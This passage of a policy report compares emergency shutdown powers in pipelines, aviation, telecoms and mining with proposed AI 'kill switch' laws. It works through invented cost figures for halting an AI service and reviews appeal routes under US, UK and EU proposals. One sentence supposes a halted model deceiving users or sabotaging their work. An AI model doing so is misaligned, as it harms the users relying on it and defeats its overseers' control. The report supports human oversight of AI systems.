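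The first hour did little harm, but Colonial didn't begin restarting until the evening of 12 May, and deliveries took several more days to recover. More than 10,000 filling stations ran out of fuel, partly because drivers rushed to fill their tanks. In 2022 the federal pipeline regulator proposed a penalty of almost $1 million, saying that Colonial had not planned properly for a manual restart and that this had contributed to the shortages.

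If Colonial had been able to check its controls and restart by midday, few drivers would have noticed the shutdown. Its supervisor had to decide within minutes whether to stop the pipeline, but much of the resulting disruption depended on preparations the company should have made long before.

Another pipeline company, Enbridge, made the opposite mistake in 2010. Its rule, much like OpenAI's 30-minute one, required staff to shut down a pipeline if they couldn't explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes. On 25 July, one of its oil pipelines burst near Marshall, Michigan. Control-room staff decided that the alarms came from a gap in the column of oil, a common and harmless problem, and restarted the pumps twice. They learned of the leak more than 17 hours after the burst, when an employee of a local gas company called.

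About 843,000 gallons of oil escaped, four-fifths of it during the two restarts. The staff had broken the ten-minute rule, but they had an explanation that made it seem irrelevant. A time limit works only if someone has to check any explanation for ignoring it, and OpenAI's rule doesn't require that check either.

### Cutting mobile phone service

On 11 August 2011, San Francisco's rail operator, BART, expected a protest over a fatal shooting by its police. It switched off mobile service in several underground stations for about three hours so that protesters couldn't coordinate. BART controlled the equipment, so it didn't need a court or a phone company to agree.

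The protest didn't take place that day, though nobody can show that the cut was the reason. Passengers uninvolved in the protest couldn't call emergency services from their own phones. The federal communications regulator opened an inquiry, and in December BART adopted a policy that limited future cuts to extraordinary circumstances, with strong evidence of an imminent threat to safety. Under a stricter 2013 state law, California officials generally need a judge's order before they interrupt phone service, though in an extreme emergency they can act first and apply to the judge within hours.

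The federal government has its own procedure for cutting mobile service, Standard Operating Procedure 303. It dates from 2006, after New York authorities had responded to the London bombings by cutting mobile service in road tunnels without warning the phone companies. State or federal homeland security officials send a request to a national coordinating centre, which asks questions to test whether the cut is necessary and then contacts the companies. The centre uses a similar process to order service restored.

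A single channel protects companies from forged or contradictory orders, which the Polish railway's emergency signal couldn't do. But the government has kept the questions secret, and in 2015 a federal appeals court accepted its reasons. A bomber who plans to use a phone as a detonator might learn something from the questions, but without them outsiders can't tell what evidence would be enough to cut off a city. The government also doesn't publish how often officials have used the procedure.

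### Clearing the skies

At about 9.25am on 11 September 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration's command centre stopped all civilian take-offs in the country, 22 minutes after hijackers had crashed the second aircraft into the World Trade Center. At about 9.45am, after a third aircraft had hit the Pentagon, Ben Sliney, on his first day as the centre's national operations manager, ordered every aircraft in the air to land at the nearest suitable airport.

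Ordering aircraft to land was far riskier than stopping take-offs, which was easy because those aircraft were already on the ground. An aircraft in flight cannot stop safely until it reaches a runway. Controllers brought down about 4,500 aircraft without an accident, and Canada took in more than 200 flights bound for the United States. By shortly after noon, American airspace was clear of ordinary civilian traffic.

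Investigators found no further aircraft that the hijackers had been about to seize, so the order to land may have prevented nothing. That doesn't make it a mistake, because Sliney knew of three crashes and had reports, some of them false, of other aircraft in trouble, and nobody could tell him how many hijackers there were. Commercial flights resumed two days later. Within two weeks Congress had approved $5 billion in compensation and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees for the airlines.

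National authorities closed most of northern Europe's airspace for longer in 2010, after the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull erupted on 14 April. They used shared forecasts of where the ash would go. International guidance was for pilots to avoid ash altogether. In 1982 and 1989 jumbo jets had lost all four engines in ash clouds, and their crews had restarted them only after a long descent. Nobody had agreed on a safe concentration, so a forecast of any ash was enough to close the airspace.

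The closures cancelled about 100,000 flights and cost airlines an estimated $1.7 billion in revenue, or $17,000 a flight. Suppose a crash costs $1.6 billion, counting 150 lives at $10 million each and the aircraft at $100 million. Grounding a flight would then be worthwhile if the ash gave it more than about a 1 in 94,000 chance of crashing. Adding the losses of stranded passengers would raise that threshold. When the closures began, nobody could say whether the risk from thin ash was above or below it.

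Airlines flew test flights and pressed for airspace to reopen. On 20 April British regulators, with the engine makers' agreement, replaced the zero-ash rule with a limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre. Most flights resumed within a couple of days. Geologists who later examined the early ash found it hard and sharp enough to endanger aircraft, and concluded that the first closures had been right. Manufacturers could have agreed on a limit years earlier, but they had little reason to take on that responsibility until the zero-ash rule became so expensive.

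The reported demand for safeguards on Fable 5 that nobody could bypass was the AI equivalent of a zero-ash rule.

### An inspector's power to clear a mine

Under the federal Mine Act of 1977, US mine inspectors can order people out of a mine on the spot if they find a danger that could reasonably be expected to cause death or serious injury before anyone can fix it. The order covers only the dangerous part of the mine, and people needed for repairs may stay. It lasts until an inspector decides that the danger is gone. The company must pay the idled miners for the rest of their shift, even if the order later proves to be a false alarm.

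Coal mines also have fixed limits for methane, which can explode at concentrations of about 5 per cent. When methane reaches 1 per cent in a working area, the company must switch off electrical equipment there. At 1.5 per cent, still well below the explosive level, it must take the more disruptive step of withdrawing the miners.

Even so, 29 miners died in an explosion at West Virginia's Upper Big Branch mine in April 2010. In the previous year, inspectors had used a related power dozens of times to order miners out of parts of the mine over serious violations, but each time the company fixed the immediate problem and resumed work. An AI developer that pauses one agent after another could also miss a fault that affects them all, so somebody should review the pauses together.

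### What carries over to AI

| Power or case | Who decides | Evidence | Speed | Duration | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load shedding, Ohio, 2003 | Utility's control room | Overloaded lines and low voltage | About 24 minutes available | None, because nobody used it | A blackout affecting about 50 million people |
| Preventive shutoffs, California, 2019 | Utility | Forecast wind and dry vegetation | Before the wind arrives | Up to a week for some customers | Probably fewer fires, but large losses for customers |
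| Grid security emergency order | Energy Secretary, after a presidential finding | Actual or imminent attack, pulse or solar storm | No fixed time | 15 days, renewable with the president's approval | No public use by the end of 2025 |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Control-room supervisor | Ransom note in the office network | Just over an hour | More than five days | Fuel shortages |
| BART mobile service, 2011 | Rail operator | Expected protest | Before the protest | About three hours | No protest, then tighter rules |
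| Standard Operating Procedure 303 | Homeland security officials, through a national centre | Secret questions | Not public | Until officials restore service | Use not public |
| US airspace, 2001 | Aviation agency's operations manager | Three crashes and reports of more hijackings | About 40 minutes after the second crash | Two days | About 4,500 aircraft landed safely |
| European airspace, 2010 | National authorities | Forecast of any ash | About a day | About six days | 100,000 cancelled flights, then a measured limit |
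| Mine withdrawal order | Inspector | Danger of death or serious injury before repair | At once | Until an inspector finds the danger gone | Stops local dangers but can miss wider ones |

Colonial's supervisor and Sliney, who acted fastest, each stopped a national system from a control room without needing permission. An AI company could give its on-call staff the same authority for short halts and protect them from retaliation, as investigators recommended for grid operators. That authority won't help if the staff misread the alarm, as Enbridge's staff did.

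FirstEnergy's ten-minute requirement would also work well for AI systems. A regulator could require a developer to show that it can disconnect a stated share of its customers within ten minutes, in an order fixed beforehand. Hospitals would come last, but the developer would need to know which accounts serve them, including accounts held by software firms. Otherwise it could cut off a hospital by mistake, as Texas utilities cut off the gas facilities.

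The biggest difference is that grid operators know their system's physical limits, while nobody can calculate how many users a developer must disconnect before a model stops being dangerous. Investigators could calculate that removing 1,500 megawatts would have raised the voltage at one end of the Sammis-Star line from 90.8 to 95.9 per cent of normal, just above the 95 per cent minimum. Mine operators also know the concentration at which methane explodes.

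A grid operator can take a predictable load off the lines by disconnecting a tenth of a city's customers, but cutting off a tenth of an AI model's users may achieve nothing if the attacker is among the rest. For some dangers, a partial halt of an AI system may work only if it targets the right account or capability. An operator who doesn't know where the danger is may have to choose a much broader halt than a power grid would need.

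Other industries can also confine a danger more easily than AI operators can. Oil stays in the pipe when the pumps stop, and an inspector can find where the dangerous part of a mine ends. But an AI agent may have started work on another company's computers before the halt, or someone else may be running a copy of the model.

AI developers could set limits on what an agent may do with a wide margin, like the methane rule, and tighten or relax them as they learn which readings come before real harm. The ash limit was agreed less than a week after the closures began, but engine makers already had decades of experience with their engines, while AI developers have known their newest models for months at most.

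## What stops working when an AI service is halted

The invented example so far assumes a wrongful halt costs $10 million an hour. The real cost depends on who uses the service, how soon they suffer without it and what they can use instead. Few organisations publish this information, and much of the evidence therefore comes from failures of other computer systems.

### Using AI and needing it

An organisation needs an AI service if losing it would do serious harm before people or another system could take over the work. By that test, most AI use still looks like a convenience. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 75 per cent of British financial firms said they used AI, but they rated only 16 per cent of the uses as highly important to their business. AI made decisions with no human involvement in 2 per cent of the uses.

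According to the federal health IT office, 71 per cent of American hospitals had predictive AI connected to their patient records in 2024. Doctors would lose little if some of these tools were halted. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of studies of AI in diagnosis, describes an outside test of a sepsis-warning model that hospitals were already using. The model scored 0.63 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In a trial of GPT-4, doctors who could consult it scored 76 per cent on written cases and those who couldn't scored 74, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

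In breast screening, by contrast, a day's halt would matter little, because scans can wait. Sánchez reports a Swedish trial of almost 106,000 women in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. The AI also cut the work of reading scans by 44 per cent. If a clinic reduced its staff to match and the AI then stopped, the remaining radiologists would have 79 per cent more to read. After a month without the AI, the clinic would have a long queue, unless it stopped having two radiologists check each scan.

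Halting a large general model might not affect that clinic, because screening tools are usually small specialised models supplied by another company. A hospital could therefore depend heavily on AI and lose only its letter-drafting tool when a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic halts a model. Surveys of "AI use" tend not to distinguish between general models and specialised ones.

Figures for government and utilities are even less helpful. The US government's 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses of AI outside defence and intelligence, and agencies marked 227 as possibly affecting people's rights or safety. That label is a poor guide to what would happen if a system stopped, because it concerns the harm the system might do while running. Power and water companies use AI to forecast demand and spot failing equipment, but there seems to be no public count of plants that could not run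 without it.

Cyber defence probably has the strongest claim to need the largest models. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists strengthening systems and detecting threats among the jobs AI can speed up. Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that attackers with AI may exploit newly published flaws sooner, leaving less time to fix them. If a halt took AI away from defenders but not attackers, it would be even harder to fix those flaws in time.

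For now, though, the NCSC advises that AI should complement human experts. Its more ambitious project, Cyber Shield, would have AI agents find and repair weaknesses in government and critical networks on their own. Lagonsin (2026) described it as a plan in July, in *UK cyber agency plans AI shield for critical networks*. If the NCSC builds it, a halt will cause far more disruption than it would today.

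### What outages have cost

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair each machine by hand. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion.

Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, measured the effect on hospitals using probes of their internet addresses, which the researchers were already running every few hours to detect cyberattacks. Of 2,232 American hospitals with data, 759 lost at least one service on the day of the outage. The researchers examined 1,098 failed services one by one and judged that 239 related directly to patient care, including fetal monitors, scans and patient records. More than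 half of the failures were in services such as donation pages and test systems, or in services the researchers couldn't identify.

Most services came back within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days. CrowdStrike called the study "junk science" because the researchers had not checked that the affected hospitals used its software, and a Microsoft cloud service had also failed at around the same time. The count may therefore be somewhat too high, but it may also be too low, since an outside probe can't detect a crashed computer on a ward.

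In 2024, a CrowdStrike update disrupted thousands of organisations at once, much as a developer would by withdrawing an AI model. But the update crashed whole computers. If only an AI model stopped, hospitals would still have their patient records, so the 2024 losses are better treated as an upper limit for most hospitals today.

Outages of AI services themselves have done less visible damage. On 10 June 2025, a routine update cut many of OpenAI's chips off from its network. At the worst point, about a third of requests to ChatGPT failed, and the problems lasted much of the day. The press reported mainly on frustrated office workers and students.

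On 20 October 2025, a fault in the system that directs traffic to one of the Amazon cloud division's databases in Virginia took down thousands of companies' services, and customers of several British banks could not get into their accounts. Engineers corrected the original fault in under three hours, but other Amazon services had failed in the meantime, and full recovery took about fifteen hours.

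These outages all ended within a day or so for most customers because engineers began restoring service at once. A halt can last much longer, as the June suspension did, because the person who ordered it may want it to continue. Nobody has yet seen what happens when a model that hospitals and banks depend on is unavailable for weeks.

### What happens to patients

The nearest evidence comes from ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a hospital's computers and demand money. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article about the CrowdStrike failure, says that when an attack forces a hospital onto its backup procedures, the hospital relies on them for more than 24 days on average, which costs about $10 million, or roughly $17,000 an hour.

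In May 2021 an attack disabled the computers of Scripps Health, a hospital group in San Diego. Researchers studied two nearby emergency departments that belonged to a different group, comparing the four weeks before the attack with the four weeks from its start. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35 per cent. The number of patients who left before seeing a doctor rose from 158 to 360, and confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47. The study had no comparison city and measured crowding rather than deaths, but it shows that a computer outage at one hospital group can strain hospitals outside it.

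Economists at the University of Minnesota compared deaths at hospitals hit by ransomware with deaths at other hospitals, using records from Medicare, the public insurance scheme that mainly covers people over 65. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths rose from about 3 in 100 to about 4 in 100. They estimated that ransomware killed between 42 and 67 Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021. These figures are based on a small number of attacks, and leave out younger patients and anyone who died after an ambulance took them to a hospital further away.

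Individual deaths are harder to attribute. In June 2025 King's College Hospital, a London trust, said that a long wait for a blood test during a 2024 cyberattack on its laboratory supplier was one of the factors that contributed to a patient's death.

A hospital that loses an AI tool is much better off than one that loses its records and laboratory results. These studies can't give a death rate for an AI halt, but they suggest looking for harm among patients who are already seriously ill and in neighbouring hospitals.

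### Whether staff can still do the work

A fallback usually means people doing the job the way they did it before. That assumes they still can.

A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies by 19 experienced doctors at four Polish clinics. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. The clinics had introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, but the doctors did not use it for every patient. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after, 1,443 in total. Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. At that rate, in a halt covering 1,000 examinations, doctors would miss adenomas in 60 patients that they would have found before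 the AI was introduced.

Sánchez considers the finding a signal that needs further testing. Nobody assigned patients to the two periods at random, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier.

A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill after doctors stopped using AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The less experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 32 per cent of patients before they had AI, 40 per cent with it and 36 per cent afterwards. The experienced doctors' rate stayed at 27 or 28 per cent throughout.

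The Norwegian and Polish results conflict less than they seem to. For the experienced doctors, the Norwegian trial's margin of error allows for a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. The Norwegian measure also leaves out the smallest growths. AI helped mostly with small growths in an earlier randomised trial that Sánchez describes, so doctors might lose the habit of searching for those first. Three of the seven less experienced doctors in the Norwegian trial did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so it provides little evidence about them individually.

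The doctors in both studies had learned to do colonoscopies before they had AI, so neither study can show what happens to a doctor who trains with AI from the first day.

### A simple estimate of the cost

The cost of a halt can be estimated by multiplying four numbers:

loss = users × loss per user per hour × hours × (1 − share of the loss that a fallback prevents)

Users differ so much that it makes sense to do this separately for each group. All the figures in this table are invented, but the hospital figure is set well below the $17,000 an hour for a ransomware attack because a hospital keeps its other systems when an AI service is halted.

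| Group | Organisations | Loss per hour each, without a fallback | Share the fallback prevents | Total loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 1,000 | $5,000 | 60% | $2.0 million |
| Banks | 500 | $20,000 | 70% | $3.0 million |
| Utilities | 200 | $10,000 | 90% | $0.2 million |
| Other businesses | 100,000 | $80 | 40% | $4.8 million |
| All | 101,700 | | | $10.0 million |

This adds up to the $10 million an hour of the earlier example, so a twenty-hour halt costs $200 million. Without any fallbacks it would cost $500 million. If hospitals and banks improved their fallbacks enough to prevent 90 per cent of their losses, the cost would fall to $130 million. At that lower cost, the chance of danger needed to justify a full halt would fall from 0.99 to about 0.65 per cent. The single alarm in the earlier example, which indicated a 0.9 per cent chance of danger, would then be enough.

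Almost half the loss in the table comes from ordinary businesses that lose $80 an hour each. Those losses matter, but they don't involve deaths, and an official might reasonably care more about the $2 million in the hospital row. Deaths and injuries are best listed separately, at least until studies are good enough to estimate a rate for them.

For a real model, the developer could supply the number of customers, but the customers would have to work out what they would lose in an hour without the tool.

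### Why a long halt costs more than its share

The formula treats the twentieth hour as no worse than the first. Usually it is worse, because undone work piles up.

Suppose a hospital pharmacy receives 100 prescriptions an hour to check. It can check up to 120 an hour with AI but only 70 by hand, so the backlog grows by 30 an hour during a halt. Once the AI is running again, the pharmacy can clear 20 of the backlog an hour, because new prescriptions keep arriving. A two-hour halt leaves a backlog of 60, which takes three hours to clear. A ten-hour halt leaves 300, which takes fifteen hours. The total waiting time across all prescriptions is 150 hours for the short halt and 3,750 for the long one, so a halt five times as long causes 25 times as much waiting.

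Fallbacks also wear out. Nurses can work a double shift on Monday, but not every day for a fortnight.

Delta Air Lines is the best-known example from the CrowdStrike failure. Other large American airlines were mostly back to normal within a day or two, but Delta's crew-assignment software couldn't keep up with the number of changes. The airline cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, most of them long after the 78 minutes in which the faulty update was available. Delta put its loss at $500 million, though CrowdStrike disputes its responsibility for that.

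Restarting a service can cause further problems. When Google's cloud service failed on 12 June 2025, servers in its largest American region restarted at the same time and overloaded a database they shared. That region took longer to recover than the others.

After a few days, many businesses will have moved to another model, and their losses will level off. A very short halt can also be expensive for its length, because an agent that stops halfway through a job may have to start again. If every halt wastes $5 million of half-finished work, a one-hour halt that would otherwise cost $10 million costs $15 million.

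### Why customers fail together

Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different AI tool, and each tool fails on 1 day in 1,000. On a typical bad day one hospital has a problem, and ten will almost never fail at once. If all 100 use the same model and it fails just as often, they all fail together about once every three years. The average number of days lost is the same in both cases. But a hospital with a problem normally sends patients to its neighbours, as in San Diego, and that stops working when the neighbours have the same problem.

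The usual advice is to have a second supplier. TechRepublic suggests that a company hit by a government order would need another model it could switch to immediately. Small firms may find that hard. Darren Guccione, head of the security company Keeper Security, says in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that they are more likely to depend on the same few models. In the Bank of England's survey, the three most common outside suppliers of models made up 44 per cent of all the suppliers that firms named.

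Two suppliers may also share a weakness that the customer can't see. On 18 November 2025 an oversized file crashed systems at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large part of the web. For about three hours many people could reach neither ChatGPT nor Claude, so keeping one as a fallback for the other didn't help them. If two models are each unavailable 1 per cent of the time and a fifth of the failures have a shared cause, they are down together about 0.2 per cent of the time, twenty times as often as if the failures were unrelated.

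Relying on another developer's model as a backup is riskier in a deliberate halt than in an outage. Some jailbreaks work on several developers' models, so an official with good reason to halt one might have good reason to halt its competitors too. A fallback that uses no large model, such as a printed checklist or an older rule-based program, avoids this risk.

### Making a halt cheaper without leaving the danger running

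Every measure that reduces the harm a halt causes keeps part of the service running, and whether that is wise depends on where the danger is.

Slowing an AI system works against dangers that require many requests. A limit of ten requests an hour would ruin a fraud that depends on a million messages, but an attacker who needs only 200 requests to break into a power company would still finish in twenty hours. That may be long enough to catch him, but only if somebody is watching. The limit also keeps honest customers from getting enough service, unless the developer gives essential customers priority.

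Removing one capability is better than a full shutdown when investigators know which capability is dangerous. A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, which is about financial firms, recommends being able to block an agent's tools, revoke its passwords and freeze its task queue separately. It contrasts this with shutting a data centre, which could also stop trading, settlement and the systems that measure a bank's risks. Freezing the queue matters because tasks already in it can run after the model has stopped. Gulf News adds that staff would have to find any payment the agent had already sent and check whether they could still cancel it.

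Returning to an earlier model ends the danger if it comes from something new in the current one, such as a greater ability to write attack code. It does nothing about a stolen password and little about a flaw that both versions share. Customers also need to have tested the older model beforehand. If a bank has spent six months adjusting its instructions to one version, the previous version may respond to them incorrectly, and the bank would avoid an outage but get repeated errors.

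In the invented table, exempting essential users such as hospitals, banks and utilities would reduce the loss from $10 million to $4.8 million an hour, while still cutting off over 98 per cent of the organisations. This is probably right if the danger is criminals misusing the model, provided that the exempt accounts are well guarded. It would be a terrible choice if the model itself were deceiving its users or sabotaging their work, because the developer would be leaving it running where it could do most harm, and those users would need a different system instead.

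Where AI controls physical equipment, engineers have to choose the safe state in advance. Suppose an AI system sets the chlorine dose at a water plant. If it stops and the pump stays at the last setting, a bad dose chosen just before the halt will continue. The pump should instead switch to a fixed dose that chemists have already approved. This removes the danger, as long as the AI also loses its connection to the pump.

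Advance notice gives customers time to start their fallbacks. Suppose that takes an hour in the example. An immediate halt then costs $25 million in the first hour instead of $10 million, so an hour's warning saves $15 million. But if the danger is real and does $20 billion of damage over a day, waiting an hour allows another $833 million of damage. Warning customers first is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of danger is below about 1.8 per cent. In the example, the chance is below that after a single alarm, but it is 45 per cent after two independent alarms.

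The AI Kill Switch Act, a draft bill in the U.S. Congress, leaves little time to warn users before a shutdown. A developer must tell users about an order, and how it affects them, "as soon as practicable" after receiving it. The same deadline applies to the developer's other duties under the order, so a hospital could easily learn of a shutdown after the model had stopped.

### Preparing and practising

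On 20 August 2026 the NCSC published interim advice for organisations that run AI agents, prompted by that summer's incidents. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* quotes its central demand, that an organisation "should always be able to 'pull the plug'" immediately. The NCSC adds that stopping the agent's program may not be enough, so staff should also be able to cut its network access and its link to the model. Each agent should have its own identity and named people responsible for it. Until its controls are shown to work, an organisation may want to run experiments only in office hours, when more people are around to intervene.

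Formal guidance will later replace the NCSC's current advice on agentic AI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*. The current advice is good for ending the danger, but it concentrates on stopping the agent, and a deployer must also decide who will do the agent's work an hour later. An earlier document from the NCSC and its partners in four other countries came closer to addressing that question. Information Security Buzz reports that it told organisations to put resilience and the ability to reverse an agent's actions before efficiency gains.

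Some companies are trying to use their contracts to secure ways to stop AI. Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, says in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* that customers already ask suppliers for controls that would let them slow or stop an AI product. Far fewer seem to have tested such controls. In a Kiteworks survey of 459 security and compliance professionals, reported by ITPro, 79 per cent said their organisation had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time, compared with the 60 per cent Kiteworks had forecast. Kiteworks sells security software, so it benefits from alarming numbers, but even half that share would be worrying.

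The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), as first introduced, would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to have a plan for running the facility without AI, review the plan every year and test it. They would also have had to be able to return the infrastructure to human control within a reasonable time, and to consider the disruption a full shutdown would cause before carrying one out.

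Amendments removed these duties. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that the final law has only a softer requirement for a risk management policy. The text in force, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), lets the operator write that policy after the AI is running. The policy must be reasonable and take account of a recognised standard, such as the US government's framework for AI risk, which covers switching a system off. A careful operator would therefore include a shutdown plan, though others could argue that the law doesn't require one. The version that the Montana Legislature passed also excludes cybersecurity tools and most chatbots.

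Other states can copy Montana's weaker text. ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, has a model bill, the *Right to Compute Act*, that contains no duty to prepare for a shutdown. The *Virginia Digital Innovation and Infrastructure Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the Virginia General Assembly that January, would make operators follow their policy and review it every year. In return, they would get protection from some lawsuits if the AI failed, though not from claims for injury or death. The bill would not require them to show that they could run a power station or a water plant with the AI off.

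An organisation can practise halting an AI system before a law requires it. For example, a bank could switch off its payment agent for an hour on a quiet morning and count how many payments its staff can handle. That count would replace a guess in the cost table. The test would also show staff who has the passwords, and it would probably reveal a few connections that nobody had written down.

Hospitals have to be more careful, because a drill that takes away a useful tool can harm the patients treated that day. In one of the colonoscopy trials that Sánchez reviews, doctors found adenomas in 55 per cent of patients with AI and 40 per cent without it, so doctors working without AI one day a month would miss more of them. Reading scans is easier to practise safely. A radiologist can study the scan alone and record an opinion before looking at the AI's answer. This keeps the skill in use and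 takes some extra time, but doesn't cause the hospital to miss cancers.

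## Appeal, restart and compensation after a wrongful halt

Even an official who applies the evidence threshold correctly will halt many safe systems, and much of the damage will fall on customers who did nothing wrong. The developer and its customers need a fast way to get a mistaken order reversed, and someone has to decide whether to compensate them for their losses.

### Acting first and hearing objections later

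In 1906 Chicago's health inspectors told a cold-storage company to hand over 47 barrels of poultry that they said had gone putrid. A city ordinance let them destroy such food without a hearing. The company refused and sued, arguing that due process under the Constitution entitled it to a hearing first, and that the poultry could safely be kept in cold storage until then. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. Chicago* (1908), the US Supreme Court ruled for the city, holding that a legislature may let inspectors destroy dangerous food at once, even if they could have stored it until a hearing.

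The owner's protection was the right to sue afterwards over the destroyed poultry. The inspectors would then have had to convince a jury that the meat had been unfit to eat, and an honest mistake would not have been a defence. Federal officials today face much less risk, because since 1988 anyone harmed by a federal employee's negligence at work has had to sue the government instead. The government has kept broad immunity for itself.

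The Court returned to the question in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981). A 1977 law required federal inspectors to stop a surface mine immediately if a violation put the public in immediate danger or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. Coal companies objected that they got no hearing before being shut down, and cited orders that had turned out to be mistaken. The Court replied that mistakes occur in every regulatory programme, and upheld the law because it gave inspectors a definite standard and companies a prompt way to object. A company could ask for temporary relief, which officials had to answer within five days, and could then go to court. Under the law, a stop order lapses after 30 days unless officials have held a public hearing at or near the mine.

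A hearing held after a suspension must be prompt. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), New York had suspended a harness-racing trainer for 15 days after one of his horses failed a drug test. The Supreme Court accepted that the state could suspend him before hearing him. But it ruled that the lack of a guaranteed prompt hearing afterwards was unconstitutional, because he could have served the whole suspension before anyone decided whether he deserved it.

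An AI halt could easily have the same defect, since most of its damage may come in the first few days. The need for speed is also the only reason to skip the hearing. An official may have no time to listen to the developer on the first afternoon, but she will have time by the third day.

### How long a mistaken order could last

The AI Kill Switch Act, in the July draft before the U.S. Congress, gives a developer 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer, the request counts as refused. A mistaken order could therefore last seven days before the developer got a decision, and the request could be refused without anyone having read it.

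If a mistaken halt would last seven days, officials need stronger evidence to order one. At the example's steady $10 million an hour, a week's halt costs $1.68 billion, and if a justified halt still averts a net $20 billion, the evidence threshold rises from about 1 per cent to 7.7 per cent. If the developer could get a mistaken order lifted within a day, the threshold would be only 1.2 per cent. A quick appeal shortens mistaken halts and lets officials act on weaker evidence, so it helps both people who worry about false alarms and people who worry about missed ones.

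Counting silence as refusal has some merit, since the developer at least knows after a week that it has lost. It can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order, and the draft does not clearly require it to wait for the Secretary's decision first. The court could suspend the order while it considers the case, if the developer showed that it would probably win and would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. If the court refused, the developer could easily wait most of a year for a full ruling.

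The draft sets no date on which an order expires and doesn't require the Secretary to lift it when the danger has passed. She must audit the company after a halt, but only to check that it obeyed. She must also send Congress a report on the incident and her reasons, with no deadline. A useful provision requires the developer to preserve the model's weights and operating records, so that it can restart the same model later and argue from the evidence.

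California's recommendations set no number of days either. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announces that the state would have authority to order an "immediate shutdown in an emergency". According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would stay in force during judicial review, but a developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and withdraw the order once the imminent danger had passed. A judge can rule on an urgent request within days, so a mistaken order might end quickly, but it might also last as long as the lawsuit. The state's Office of Emergency Services would also investigate after every order and revise its guidance, which would make it responsible for noticing mistaken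 orders.

Sobel's British amendment, *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), lets the High Court cancel a measure and order compensation, which is more than either American proposal offers. But this applies only to a second set of powers, which ministers could use against an operator they suspected of breaking the rules. The clause gives no such right to an operator that shut down its data centre as soon as the minister told it to, so, read literally, it treats that operator worse than one suspected of breaking the rules. The operator could still ask a court to review the order under general British law, but courts there seldom award damages for a public authority's mistake. Ministers would also have to explain a shutdown to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate. That might embarrass them into ending the shutdown, but Parliament's disapproval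 wouldn't lift it.

Under the EU's AI Act, a national regulator that finds an AI system dangerous can give the company up to 15 working days to correct or withdraw it, and can then restrict the system. The regulator must hear the company first unless the matter is too urgent. Other governments and the European Commission then have three months to object, and if none does, the restriction counts as justified. If one does, the Commission has six months from the original notification to decide. A mistaken restriction could last that long, although the company could go to a national court in the meantime.

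If the Commission asks a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model under Article 93, the developer has two months to challenge the request in the EU's courts. The courts usually take more than a year to give judgment. A court's president can suspend the request much sooner, but only if the developer shows that the matter is urgent and that its case is serious.

None of this was available in June. Under export control rules, a company has 45 days to appeal to the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, who only has to decide within a reasonable time. Lutnick had signed the Fable 5 order himself, so an appeal would have gone to his own subordinate.

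| Law or proposal | Who has a right to challenge an order | Time limit for a decision | Whether the system stays off meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Developer | Five days after the petition for the Secretary, none for the court | Yes, unless the court suspends the order |
| California's recommendations | Developer | None stated | Yes, unless a court suspends the order |
| Sobel's amendment | Operator or provider, if ministers use the enforcement powers | None stated | Yes, unless a court intervenes |
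| EU AI Act, national restriction | The company concerned; other governments and the Commission can object | Six months for the Commission | Yes, in that country |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | Developer | None for the court | Yes, unless the court suspends the measure |
| Export controls, as used in June | Developer | "Reasonable time" | Yes, unless the under secretary suspends the order |

Under Anthropic's draft bill, a judge would hear the developer before any halt. A wrongly accused developer might therefore lose no time, but a system that should be halted would keep running until the judge decided. Kennedy's bill creates no government order that anyone could appeal.

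### Whether hospitals and the public can appeal

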